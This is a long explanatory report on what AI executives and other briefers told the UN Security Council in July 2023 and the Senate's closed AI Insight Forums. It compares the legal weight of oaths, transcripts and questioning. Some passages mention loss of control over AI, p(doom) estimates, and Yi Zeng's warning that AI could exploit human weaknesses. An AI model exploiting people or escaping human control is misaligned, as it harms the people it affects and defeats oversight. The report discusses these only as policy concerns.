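# What AI executives told the US Senate's closed forums and the UN Security Council in 2023

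## What an oath, a transcript and questioning add to a statement

In 2023, leaders of AI companies warned governments in two unusual settings that their technology posed very large risks. On 18 July, the UN Security Council held a public meeting on AI where Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a briefing. Between 13 September and 6 December, four US senators, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, hosted nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The speakers in both settings were invited and did not take an oath.

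The warnings mostly concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One danger under debate was loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some people in the field estimate the probability that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and a person's estimate is called their p(doom).

Calling all such statements "testimony" obscures whether the speaker could have refused to come, whether he swore to tell the truth, whether the public could watch, and whether anyone kept an official record of the words. These four conditions vary independently. A Senate committee can subpoena a witness, swear him in behind closed doors and keep a full transcript that no outsider sees. The same committee can hold a televised hearing at which nobody takes an oath. A meeting without press in the room can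 still leave documents, as the forums left written statements from participants.

| Setting | Attendance | Oath | Doors | Official record of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee hearing | Usually by invitation; subpoena possible | At the committee's discretion | Open | Public transcript or recording |
| Closed session of a Senate committee | Same | Same | Closed, after a public vote | Transcript or recording, unless a majority votes against one |
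| AI Insight Forum | Invitation | None | Closed | No public transcript |
| Security Council meeting | Invitation, for briefers | None | Open unless the Council decides otherwise | Verbatim record |
| Security Council informal consultations | Council members | None | Closed | None |

### The Senate's open-meeting rule

Rule XXVI, paragraph 5(b), of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* makes committee meetings, including hearings, open by default. To close one, a member must make a motion and another must second it. The committee may then go into closed session, but only to discuss whether one of six listed grounds applies. Immediately afterwards, a majority of the committee's members must approve the closure in a recorded vote in open session. The closure can cover a series of meetings on one subject for at most fourteen calendar days.

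The six grounds are fairly narrow:

- secrets of national defence or foreign relations
- internal staff matters
- accusations against an individual, or a clear invasion of someone's privacy
- the identity of informers and the secrets of criminal investigations
- trade secrets and certain commercial information that the government holds in confidence
- anything that another law or regulation requires the government to keep confidential

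The list does not include a wish for a franker conversation. Some of what an AI company might tell senators would qualify, such as unpublished details of a model or a weakness with military uses. A general discussion of how dangerous AI might become would be much harder to fit under any item on the list.

Under paragraph 5(e), a committee must also keep a complete transcript or electronic recording of every meeting, including closed ones, unless a majority of its members vote not to. For open meetings, it must put a recording or transcript online within 21 business days. Paragraph 10 makes committee records the property of the Senate and gives every senator access to them, so a later Congress can consult any record of a closed meeting.

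All of these duties fall on committees, and a note to the rule defines "each committee" as the standing, select and special committees. The four hosts were not a committee of any of these kinds, so the open-meeting rule did not cover the forums. Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues had invited people to talk to senators, as members of Congress do all the time on a smaller scale. They could keep the press out without a listed ground or a public vote, and they did not have to make a transcript. They also lacked the subpoena power that paragraph 1 gives to standing committees, so nobody had to come. The Senate's Rule XXI, which lets senators close the doors of the full chamber for business that may require secrecy, did not apply either, because a forum was not a sitting of the Senate.

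The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it does not cover Congress. The public therefore cannot use it to demand any notes a senator's aide took at a forum.

### What happens at an ordinary hearing

The natural comparison is a committee hearing, such as the one where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared a week after the Council meeting. Any senator may legally administer an oath to a witness, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most committees rarely require one at legislative hearings, where members gather information for possible laws. Oaths are more common at investigative hearings and at hearings on nominees for office. So the missing oath does not by itself set the forums apart from the usual way Congress hears from company executives.

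Questioning and the record of it distinguish testimony from a written statement more clearly. A witness normally files a written text at least a day ahead, summarises it aloud and then takes questions. Several committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Senators often send further questions in writing, and a committee may print the answers with the transcript. According to the Congressional Research Service, questioning lets senators clarify what a witness has asserted, get him to expand on it, build a public record and collect information for later decisions. A written statement alone provides information but does little for the other three purposes. For example, an executive can write that his company takes catastrophic risk seriously without having to explain what it would do if a model failed a safety test.

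The procedure lets senators press a witness, but each has only five minutes and can spend all of it on a speech.

### Perjury

A statement made under oath is subject to the general perjury statute, section 1621 of Title 18 of the US Code. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that a speaker commits this crime if he takes an oath before a competent tribunal, officer or person, in a case where federal law authorises the oath, and then wilfully states something material that he does not believe to be true. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the body that hears it, or could influence it, even if it changed no one's mind. The maximum prison term is five years.

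The element of belief matters a great deal for warnings about AI because so many of them are forecasts. Suppose an executive swears that his p(doom) is 10 per cent. He commits perjury only if he does not believe the figure, and a prosecutor would have to prove that, perhaps with a private message in which he gave a very different one. The oath does not make the estimate more accurate. It adds more to statements about facts the speaker knows, such as whether the company tested a model before release or what the tests found.

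An oath also does little against skilful evasion. At a bankruptcy hearing, a man was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but he had had a personal account as well. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because an answer that is literally true but unresponsive is not perjury. The remedy lies in what the Court called the "questioner's acuity", which means someone has to notice that the witness has answered a different question and ask again.

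The oath, the questioning and the transcript are therefore worth more together than apart. Bronston's case depended on the exact words of one question and one answer, and nobody could have argued it from a bystander's recollection. Section 1621 also has a two-witness requirement, which makes proof harder. If nobody wrote down a sworn statement, a prosecutor could seldom prosecute the speaker for lying.

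### False statements without an oath

Speakers who take no oath may still be liable under section 1001 of the same title. It covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or uses a document they know contains one, in a matter within the jurisdiction of any of the three branches of the US government. The usual maximum sentence is again five years. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. Merely omitting the fact is not enough, and the Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors must also show that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it.

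For Congress, however, subsection (c) limits this to two categories. One is administrative matters, such as payment claims, payroll and documents that the law requires people to submit. The other is "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a congressional committee, subcommittee, commission or office, consistent with the rules of the chamber.

Congress set this limit deliberately. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on whether section 1001 applied to Congress at all, legislators set out to restore it, and some wanted it to cover everything anyone told them. The House Judiciary Committee argued against this in its report on the bill, *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996). It said that without an exception the section would apply to constituents' letters and all unsworn testimony, and that fear of prosecution might discourage people from giving Congress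 information. The committee knew of no case in which prosecutors had used section 1001 against opinions offered in unsworn testimony, but it was unwilling to pass a broad criminal law and trust prosecutors to use it sparingly. Its reasoning is also the best general defence of unsworn settings, since people may say more when a mistake cannot lead to a criminal inquiry.

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 1001 covered what people said at the AI Insight Forums, and the question should count as unsettled. The argument that it did would rest on two loose words, "review" and "office". "Review" is broader than "investigation". It was not in the version that the House committee explained, and was added in the final text of the U.S. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*. "Office" could conceivably include the office of the majority leader. Prosecutors have used the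 subsection outside committees. In *United States v. Bowser* (2018), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, they charged a congressman's former chief of staff with false statements to the Office of Congressional Ethics, which is not a committee. The House set up that office by resolution in 2008 to look into alleged misconduct, as Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) recounts.

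The opposing argument seems stronger. The ethics office had a mandate from the House and was investigating a particular matter, whereas the forums were policy discussions among invited guests. The courts have also read the subsection strictly. In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), the D.C. Circuit threw out a Capitol Police officer's conviction under section 1001. During the 2001 anthrax scare, he had left white powder at a security post with a note telling people to inhale it. He said it was sweetener and that he had meant it as a joke. The court held that prosecutors must prove that a false statement to the legislative branch falls into one of the subsection's two categories, and for the second, that the speaker made it in an investigation or review already under way. Investigators were looking into real anthrax letters at the time, but that was not enough. By that standard, a prosecutor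 would have to name the review to which a forum participant was contributing and the congressional authority behind it. *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, describes the second category simply as congressional investigations, which would exclude the forums.

This doubt also applies to ordinary hearings. The Congressional Research Service includes congressional hearings among the settings where section 1001 applies, but a hearing still has to count as an investigation or review. That is less certain when a committee is considering a new law than when it is trying to find out what a company did.

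### The Security Council's rules

The Security Council has no equivalent of the oath or the subpoena. Rule 39 of the UN Security Council's *Provisional Rules of Procedure* lets it invite UN staff or "other persons" whom it considers competent to supply information or other help. The UN calls a guest who informs the Council without speaking for a member state a briefer. The chair cited this rule when he invited Clark and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in July 2023. Section 1001 would not apply to a briefer who misled the Council, at least on its plain words, because a Council meeting is not a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the US government.

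The Council does better on openness and records. Under rule 48, it meets in public unless it decides otherwise, but it must discuss its recommendation of a new Secretary-General in private. Unlike a Senate committee, it can close a meeting without citing a reason from a fixed list. Rule 49 requires a verbatim record, available to members by 10 a.m. on the next working day, although the Council has at times waived the deadline. Private meetings also have records, and the Council has later published several of them.

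The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the verbatim record of the July meeting, may not exactly match what was said. It is marked "provisional", and delegations may send in corrections. It gives English speeches in the original and the rest in translation. The meeting was also filmed, so anyone who doubts the wording of a speech can check it against the film.

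These rules apply only to formal meetings, and the Council does much of its work elsewhere. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* puts meetings and consultations at about 680 hours a year, in addition to unseen hours of drafting, messages and negotiation. Before 2023, members had touched on AI at Arria-formula meetings, which are informal gatherings organised by individual members. The July session was the Council's first formal meeting on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It has a verbatim record because it was formal. If members had heard the same warnings in their informal consultations, which are closed and have no official record, outsiders would have had to rely on what participants chose to tell them.

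## The UN Security Council meeting of 18 July 2023

The Security Council met in public, and the UN kept a film and a verbatim record of the meeting (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). Anyone can therefore check exactly what Jack Clark said, which dangers he did not mention, and whether anyone asked him about them.

### Why the UK called the meeting

Council members take turns presiding for a month, and the UK presided in July. In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, the UK's ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward (2023), announced a briefing on the opportunities and risks of AI. She attached a concept note, a short paper setting out what the UK wanted the other members to discuss. The letter and note form document S/2023/528.

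In the note, the UK suggested that AI could help the UN monitor ceasefires, clear mines and forecast where conflict would force people from their homes. It also reported that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity, and it listed nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The UK gave members three guiding questions, none of which dealt with the companies' duties: how the Council could promote safe development, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could watch for conflicts that AI might make worse.

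The UK had another reason for holding the meeting. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that the country would host the first major summit on AI safety later that year, and Security Council Report described the briefing as part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to AI. The UK government's press release that day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, also linked the meeting to the summit. In PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), James Kariuki, Woodward's deputy, gave a more general aim, saying Britain wanted a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks and of how countries could cooperate on its safe use. The Council made no decision at the meeting, and nobody had expected one.

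James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting until Woodward replaced him before the end. Three people briefed the Council: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, then Clark, then Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. On 2 July, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) had named two different outside experts, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. In its concept note, the UK gave no reason for the change. Clark and Zeng spoke by video link, according to the Associated Press report in ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023).

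### Clark's argument

Clark began with his conclusion that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies. He said they had to come together, build up their own expertise, and make powerful AI a shared project for the whole of society rather than one dictated by a few competing firms.

To explain why, Clark described how, ten years earlier, the English company DeepMind had shown how to teach an AI system to play old computer games such as Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023, he said, developers were using the same techniques to build systems that could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. Image recognition had gone from crude experiments to inspecting goods on production lines and analysing satellite pictures. He had promised at the start to describe the next few years, but he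 forecast only that these trends would continue and that new and more powerful systems would come.

Clark argued that private companies will probably go on deciding how AI develops, because they own the sophisticated computers, the large pools of data and the capital. He thought this would bring huge benefits but also threaten peace and global stability, because people could misuse AI systems, the systems are unpredictable, and so few actors develop them.

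His example of misuse was that a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. To explain unpredictability, he compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding the science of combustion. He said that people find uses for systems that their developers never foresaw, and that systems in use may also behave chaotically or show subtle problems that nobody noticed during development.

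Clark then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, and that gets cheaper and more capable over time. He said that whoever can sell a substitute for human labour gains political influence, and that anyone with enough money and data could now create an artificial expert in a given field. He asked who should have access to that power, who should be allowed to sell such experts and what kinds should exist, but he did not answer these questions.

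He ended by arguing that AI should be rigorously evaluated, as people in critical jobs such as the emergency services and the military are. He welcomed the attention to testing in proposals from the European Union, China, the United States and the UK. But he said nobody had standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, which made it hard for governments to write policies that held developers to account and gave companies an information advantage over governments. He warned that if governments did not invest in evaluation, they would risk regulatory capture, in which companies steer their own regulator, and would hand the future to a few firms.

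### Whether the call for testing follows

Clark's recommendation follows most easily from what he said about misuse and information. A government that wants to keep people from making biological weapons with AI needs to know which systems could help them do it. If it has no tests of its own, it has to rely on what the developer tells it, and good independent tests would make it less reliant.

The step from unpredictability to testing is weaker. A tester usually has to think of a danger before looking for it, and Clark had just said that users find unforeseen uses and that faults can go unnoticed until a system is in use. Tests before release would therefore miss some of the problems that worried him. The comparison with emergency workers has the same difficulty, because examiners have seen many people fail under pressure and know roughly how it happens, while nobody had comparable knowledge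 of AI. Clark did mention that people in these jobs are also tested at work, which suggests checks after release, but he did not develop the idea.

Testing does least about Clark's main theme, the concentration of power. Even if governments had a perfect test, the same companies would still own the computers, the data and the capital, and would still sell the labour. Governments would know more about the product, but they would need legal powers to act on a bad result, for instance by blocking a release. Clark said that evaluation would let governments hold companies accountable, but he did not say what a government should be able to do to a company whose system failed. He also did not explain how testing would turn AI development into the shared project he had called for at the start.

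Who runs the tests also matters. If companies design them, they keep much of their information advantage, and capture could happen through the tests themselves. Very expensive tests could favour the biggest developers. The Associated Press reported a similar objection from sceptics of AI regulation in general, who thought it could help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

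Clark's boldest claim was that any sensible approach to regulation would start with the ability to evaluate a system, and that any failed one would start with grand policy ideas unsupported by measurements. This is too strong, because some rules don't depend on such measurements. A few minutes earlier, Guterres had urged states to agree never to give up human control over nuclear weapons, which they can do without measuring what any model can do. They could also require companies to report serious accidents before anyone had agreed on a test. A company that wanted to delay binding rules would find Clark's claim useful, since measurement is never finished, although nothing in the speech shows that he intended this.

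### Whether there were really no standards

Clark said there were no standards or best practices for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. If a standard means a procedure that companies and governments have agreed on, he was about right in July 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had recently published a framework for managing AI risks, which Clark mentioned with approval. The American delegate described it at the same meeting as a voluntary set of guidelines, and it did not specify which tests a laboratory should run on a model. Clark's claim about best practices was more of an exaggeration, at least for discrimination, because researchers had published tests for biased output well before 2023. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon were much newer.

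Clark's sentence would not be accurate in 2026. The UK set up a government institute to test frontier models in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The leading companies now normally test models before release. There is still much less agreement on which tests a model should face and what results would show that it is safe, so his complaint about standards has held up better than the one about best practices.

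### What Clark left out

Clark's speech does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe". He gave no p(doom) or other probability, and he did not describe a loss of control. The closest he came was the remark about chaotic or unpredictable behaviour, which he called an even more challenging problem than misuse. But people may still be able to switch off a system that behaves unpredictably.

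He also told the Council almost nothing about his own company. He named Anthropic once, when he listed its chatbot Claude with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He did not explain how Anthropic tested its models, what the tests had found or what result would make it hold a model back. The Associated Press reported that Clark "says his company bends over backwards" to train its chatbot for safety and caution. The record of the meeting contains no such remark, so he must have made it somewhere else.

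The silence on extinction is notable because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, had both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) covered it on 30 May, seven weeks before the Council met.

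Clark's later explanation suggests that he chose a different emphasis deliberately. He published the speech as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, with a short preface in which he observed that many people in the field put safety ahead of the concentration of power, and said that he saw the two as linked. Even if developers fully solved safety, he argued, concentrated power could make society so unstable that the achievement might not mean much. He did not give the Council this reasoning. His speech presented the main danger as a few companies, including the one he co-founded, gaining too much power.

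### What Zeng and Guterres said about extinction

It was Zeng, the academic, who told the Council that AI could cause human extinction. He thought both near-term and long-term AI carried this risk, for different reasons. He had also signed the May statement.

Zeng said that existing AI systems, such as chatbots, process information and seem intelligent but have no real understanding, so nobody should trust them to make decisions as responsible agents. He objected even to chatbots that say "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. He saw this lack of understanding as part of the danger. AI might exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what humans, life and death are, he said, and people had not yet found a way to protect themselves.

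His long-term worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said that nobody had given such a system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. According to both the UN record and his own text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he added that people might first have to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment.

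Zeng did not say how AI's exploitation of human weaknesses would kill everyone, though other parts of his speech suggest a route. He warned against letting AI conduct negotiations between countries, because it could amplify deception and distrust until they led to catastrophe, and he insisted that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A war that started this way is easier to imagine than human extinction. He gave no probability or date. For the long term, he did name a specific missing safeguard, but he did not argue that superintelligence was likely to arrive. His practical request was only that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI for peace and security, and no member took this up in its speech.

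Guterres went less far than Zeng, relaying a warning from the industry without giving his own assessment. He told the Council that the creators of generative AI had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that leaders who did nothing about them would be failing present and future generations. Clark, the only person from the industry on the list, spoke next and neither repeated the warning nor disowned it.

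The Secretary-General also had more specific proposals than either expert. He welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and announced an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year. He wanted states to agree by 2026 to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. He admitted that governing AI would be hard because powerful models were already widely available, people could move them around the world leaving little trace, and private companies led the field to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies.

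### How the member states replied

All fifteen members then gave prepared statements. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States, listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses among the dangers. He did not mention extinction, a loss of control or the proposed UN body. He recalled that President Biden had met the leading AI firms in May to stress everyone's responsibility to make AI safe. He encouraged other states to endorse an American declaration that would keep military use of AI accountable to a human chain of command.

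China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke far more directly about control. He wanted to keep AI from running away "like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could press a pause button at critical moments. In one of the meeting's clearest demands on companies, he said leading firms should establish who is responsible for their systems and avoid developing or using technology that may have serious negative consequences. This came close to the subject Clark had avoided, although Zhang did not address him. Zhang also complained that certain developed countries were obstructing the technological progress of others, probably referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips.

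Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. Dmitry Polyanskiy said that far more was still unknown than known about AI, that experts would probably need years to assess the risks, and that other UN forums had already begun that work. He opposed any oversight body that stood above national governments. He had also asked an AI system whether AI threatened peace and security, and he read out its answer, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He concluded that the link between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat artificial" and that artificial intelligence agreed with him, though the answer he had just read seems to contradict this. He was close to Clark on one point, as he complained that a small group of companies and states was collecting most of the wealth from digital technology and wanted governments to take the lead in regulating AI.

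Brazil shared some of Russia's doubts about the venue, though not the tone. Its representative, Sérgio França Danese, opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that it was too early to treat AI mainly as a matter of peace and security. He preferred to hold the long-term discussion in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The day before, Security Council Report had predicted this disagreement over the venue.

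Some smaller states came closer than the United States to discussing catastrophic risks. Manuel Gonçalves of Mozambique thought people were right to be cautious when AI was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable". He proposed a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Hernán Pérez Loose of Ecuador brought up alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI serves people and does not destroy them. Ferit Hoxha of Albania called those who warned of risks to civilisation "more alarmist", but agreed that the technology raised serious questions.

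No member asked Clark a question, and he did not speak again after his briefing. Several delegates thanked him by name, but only Pascale Baeriswyl of Switzerland said which of his points she was taking up. She credited him with making it clear that governments, businesses and researchers needed a common framework. The meeting fitted eighteen speeches into about two hours and ten minutes, which left little time for an exchange. A delegate could still have asked whether Anthropic had tested Claude's ability to help with biological weapons, or whether Clark agreed with the warning that Guterres had attributed to AI's creators. Because the meeting was open, the public has a reliable record of Clark's remarks, but that record covers only what he chose to say.

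### How close the record is to the speech

The verbatim record can differ from a speaker's exact words, partly because the UN edits it. *Verbatim reporting*, the UN's description of the service, calls such a record an "edited transcript". Reporters work from written statements and sound recordings. They correct grammar, check facts and keep the style uniform, but aim to preserve the substance.

Clark estimated that his published text differed from his speech by about twenty words, with no real change of substance. The text differs from the UN record by far more, so the UN's editing probably accounts for many of the differences. Most of the differences are trivial, but a few affect the meaning.

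| Subject | Clark's published text | UN record |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of testing | "the most useful thing we can work on" | "a useful thing that we can do" |
| Understanding of AI | "we do not fully understand these systems" | "we do not understand its systems" |
| Public money for testing | It "would make sense" for governments to invest in better tests | Proposals rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest" |

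In the first row, Clark's text is probably closer to what he said. The Associated Press also reported that he called testing the most useful thing to work on, and several of its direct quotations from him match his text better than the UN's wording. The third difference is the most awkward, because a plain recommendation to governments has become a muddled statement about the purpose of testing. Clark's exact words are in the UN's film of the meeting and the original-language audio in the UN's audiovisual archive.

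The UN's own press summary of the public meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, contains much larger discrepancies than these. UN staff wrote it for the press, and it carries a note that it is not an official record. Gonçalves had called for a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. In the summary, he noted "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk, as though that evidence already existed. The summary also presents the dangers of autonomous weapons and disinformation as Polyanskiy's own points, when he was reading out an AI system's answer to argue that the threat was exaggerated.

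## How the Senate's nine closed forums worked

Schumer proposed the forums in a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, four weeks before the Security Council met. He set out his aims for AI policy, which he called the SAFE Innovation Framework, and argued that the Senate needed a new process to turn them into law.

According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), he was mainly worried about time. Congress had long experience of making law on health care or defence, but almost none on AI, and he said experts weren't even sure which questions policymakers should ask. If senators held ordinary hearings, with opening statements and five minutes of questions each, AI would "have evolved into something new" before they acted. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, workers and sceptics to argue around a table instead, "doing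 years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and lead on legislation. His ten topics for the forums included guarding against doomsday scenarios.

Schumer also said at the event that "we intend to be an open process". He was explaining how people could take part, so he probably meant he would invite many kinds of people, not that anyone could watch. In July he said senators and their staff would "just listen" while the experts talked. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door* pointed out that he did not mention then that the first forum would be closed to the press and the public.

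### Attendance

The four hosts chose the participants and invited all the other senators and relevant Senate staff to attend. In May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they published a policy roadmap with an appendix naming the participants. The counts of senators who attended are less exact. They come from Schumer, attendees' estimates and Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running account for the website Tech Policy Press, and most include senators who stayed for only part of a session.

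| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Participants | Senators reported present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | AI in general | 31 | More than 60 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 20 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No count |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as health and finance | 16 | The hosts and about 10 others |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | The hosts and 11 others, over both of the day's forums |
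| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | As for forum 5 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | The hosts and 5 others |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and doomsday scenarios | 17 | The hosts and 2 others |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | The hosts and 5 others |

Press reports usually gave 22 participants for the first forum, the number on the list VentureBeat printed beforehand. The roadmap names nine more, all from the same organisations as people on that list. Microsoft, for example, had its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. These nine also explain why *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) counted 165 guests over the series, while the roadmap's lists add up to 174. A few people are on two of the roadmap's lists, including Alex Karp of the software company Palantir and the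 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Senators' attendance fell steeply after the first forum. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that more than 60 had come, and Miller put the number above 65. For the second forum, VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* put the total at about 20, including the hosts. On 1 November, senators had to vote on amendments to a spending package, and the audience was mostly staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. For the eighth forum, on catastrophe, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the hosts. Different ways of counting could hardly explain a fall from more than 60 senators to six.

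About 60 staff members attended at least part of the second forum, and Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, saw around 80 at the seventh. Senators rely heavily on aides for technical subjects, so the number of senators in the room probably understates how many offices learned from the forums.

### Who the participants were

According to Miller, around 60 per cent of participants at the first forum came from high-profile technology companies. The list of 22 participants roughly matches that figure. Twelve led, had co-founded or had once led such a company, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jack Clark, and two more represented the aerospace and film industries. Three union presidents, several leaders of civil rights and other non-profit groups, and the AI researcher Deborah Raji also attended, so Lazzaro was wrong to write that the guests were all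 powerful technology executives.

Later panels were more mixed. Of the 108 participants at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions) and 14 from universities. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who took part in the fourth forum, told Miller she had been unhappy with the balance of the first but was glad that later ones had brought in more diverse voices.

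Thirteen of the 127 participants at the first seven forums came from unions, and five of these were at the workforce forum. The ninth forum's 21 participants included many executives from defence and technology companies, but only two people from civil liberties groups and one union president.

Outside groups had complained about the balance of participants by the second forum. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had joined more than 85 groups in urging lawmakers to work closely with civil society. Turkopticon, which organises pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, announced a letter from 24 organisations asking Schumer to put workers at the centre of the debate. It cited Axios's count of 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labour leader at the second forum.

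The forums after September had broader panels, but far fewer senators attended them. Most senators who attended any forum went only to the September one, which had the largest share of technology executives, though they may have read the written statements from the others or had staff summarise them.

### How a forum ran

The first forum took most of a day. Senator John Hickenlooper said it ran in rounds, with each participant given three minutes to speak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* (2023). With 22 speakers, one round would have taken more than an hour. Schumer and Rounds moderated, and Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether government should help regulate AI. Axios (2023) reported that the other senators could not question the executives directly.

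The later forums were shorter and looser. The second lasted about three hours, half as long as the first, and several others ran for two, often with a separate subject for each hour. Vote Smart's *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Schumer's opening remarks, in which he said that he and Young would lead the hour on privacy and thanked his Senate colleagues and staff "in the audience".

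The hosts asked questions at these meetings. At the eighth, Schumer gave all 17 participants thirty seconds each to state their p(doom), and at the ninth he asked Schmidt the first few questions. Capps told Lazzaro he was surprised by how strong and well informed the senators' questions were at the seventh, but he did not say whether senators other than the hosts asked any.

This format had some of the faults of a hearing but lacked its equal turns. At the fourth forum, 16 people shared two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about bias in bank algorithms but did not get to speak again. In a hearing, a senator who thought one witness was dominating could use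 his own five minutes to question another, but at a forum it was up to the moderators to give others time.

### What the Senate published

Schumer's office released his opening and closing remarks and the participants' written statements. His published remarks may not match what he said. *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* gives the text for the first forum "as prepared for delivery".

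The roadmap's appendix links to written statements from all but two of the 143 participants at the second to ninth forums. The exceptions are the economist Tyler Cowen at the second forum and Amanda Ballantyne, of the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, at the eighth. It has none for the first forum, which had the most senators and the most famous speakers. Some of those speakers published remarks themselves. Tech Brew (2023) quoted from a script that Zuckerberg released after the meeting.

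*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Chuck Schumer's office, introduces the written statements as "the statements made at the forum". The pages for the eighth and ninth forums use the same wording, so readers can easily mistake the statements for a record of the discussion. The roadmap more accurately calls them written statements. They are good evidence of what a person or company was willing to endorse publicly, but they cannot show whether the author repeated a point aloud, what they added, or how they answered disagreement.

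The attendance lists also differ in small ways. For the fourth forum, Miller names Janelle Jones as the representative of the Service Employees International Union, while the roadmap names Alvin Velazquez and links to his statement. The roadmap is probably right, and the union may have sent Velazquez instead of Jones at short notice.

The roadmap has a one-paragraph summary of each forum. These summaries are the closest thing to official minutes, but they don't name who said what. A typical sentence begins "Some participants noted", so a reader cannot tell whether an AI company or one of its critics made the point. The hosts wrote in the summary of the fourth forum that a number of participants "testified", but no one spoke under oath.

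The Senate published no transcript, recording or minutes of any forum. There is no public sign that anyone recorded one, but notes almost certainly exist, because Capps saw staff taking them at the seventh forum. It is not publicly known whether any have reached an archive. By custom, senators own their office papers, and many eventually give them to a library, often with limits on who can see them and when. Historians may therefore one day be able to compare several aides' notes of the same meeting. Those notes would still be second-hand accounts, but better ones than what people recalled to reporters.

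### The objections

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and objected to the exclusion of the press and the ban on questions. She told reporters that the executives were sitting at a big round table while "all of the senators are to sit there and ask no questions" (The Washington Times, 2023). She described the meeting to NBC News as technology billionaires lobbying Congress behind closed doors.

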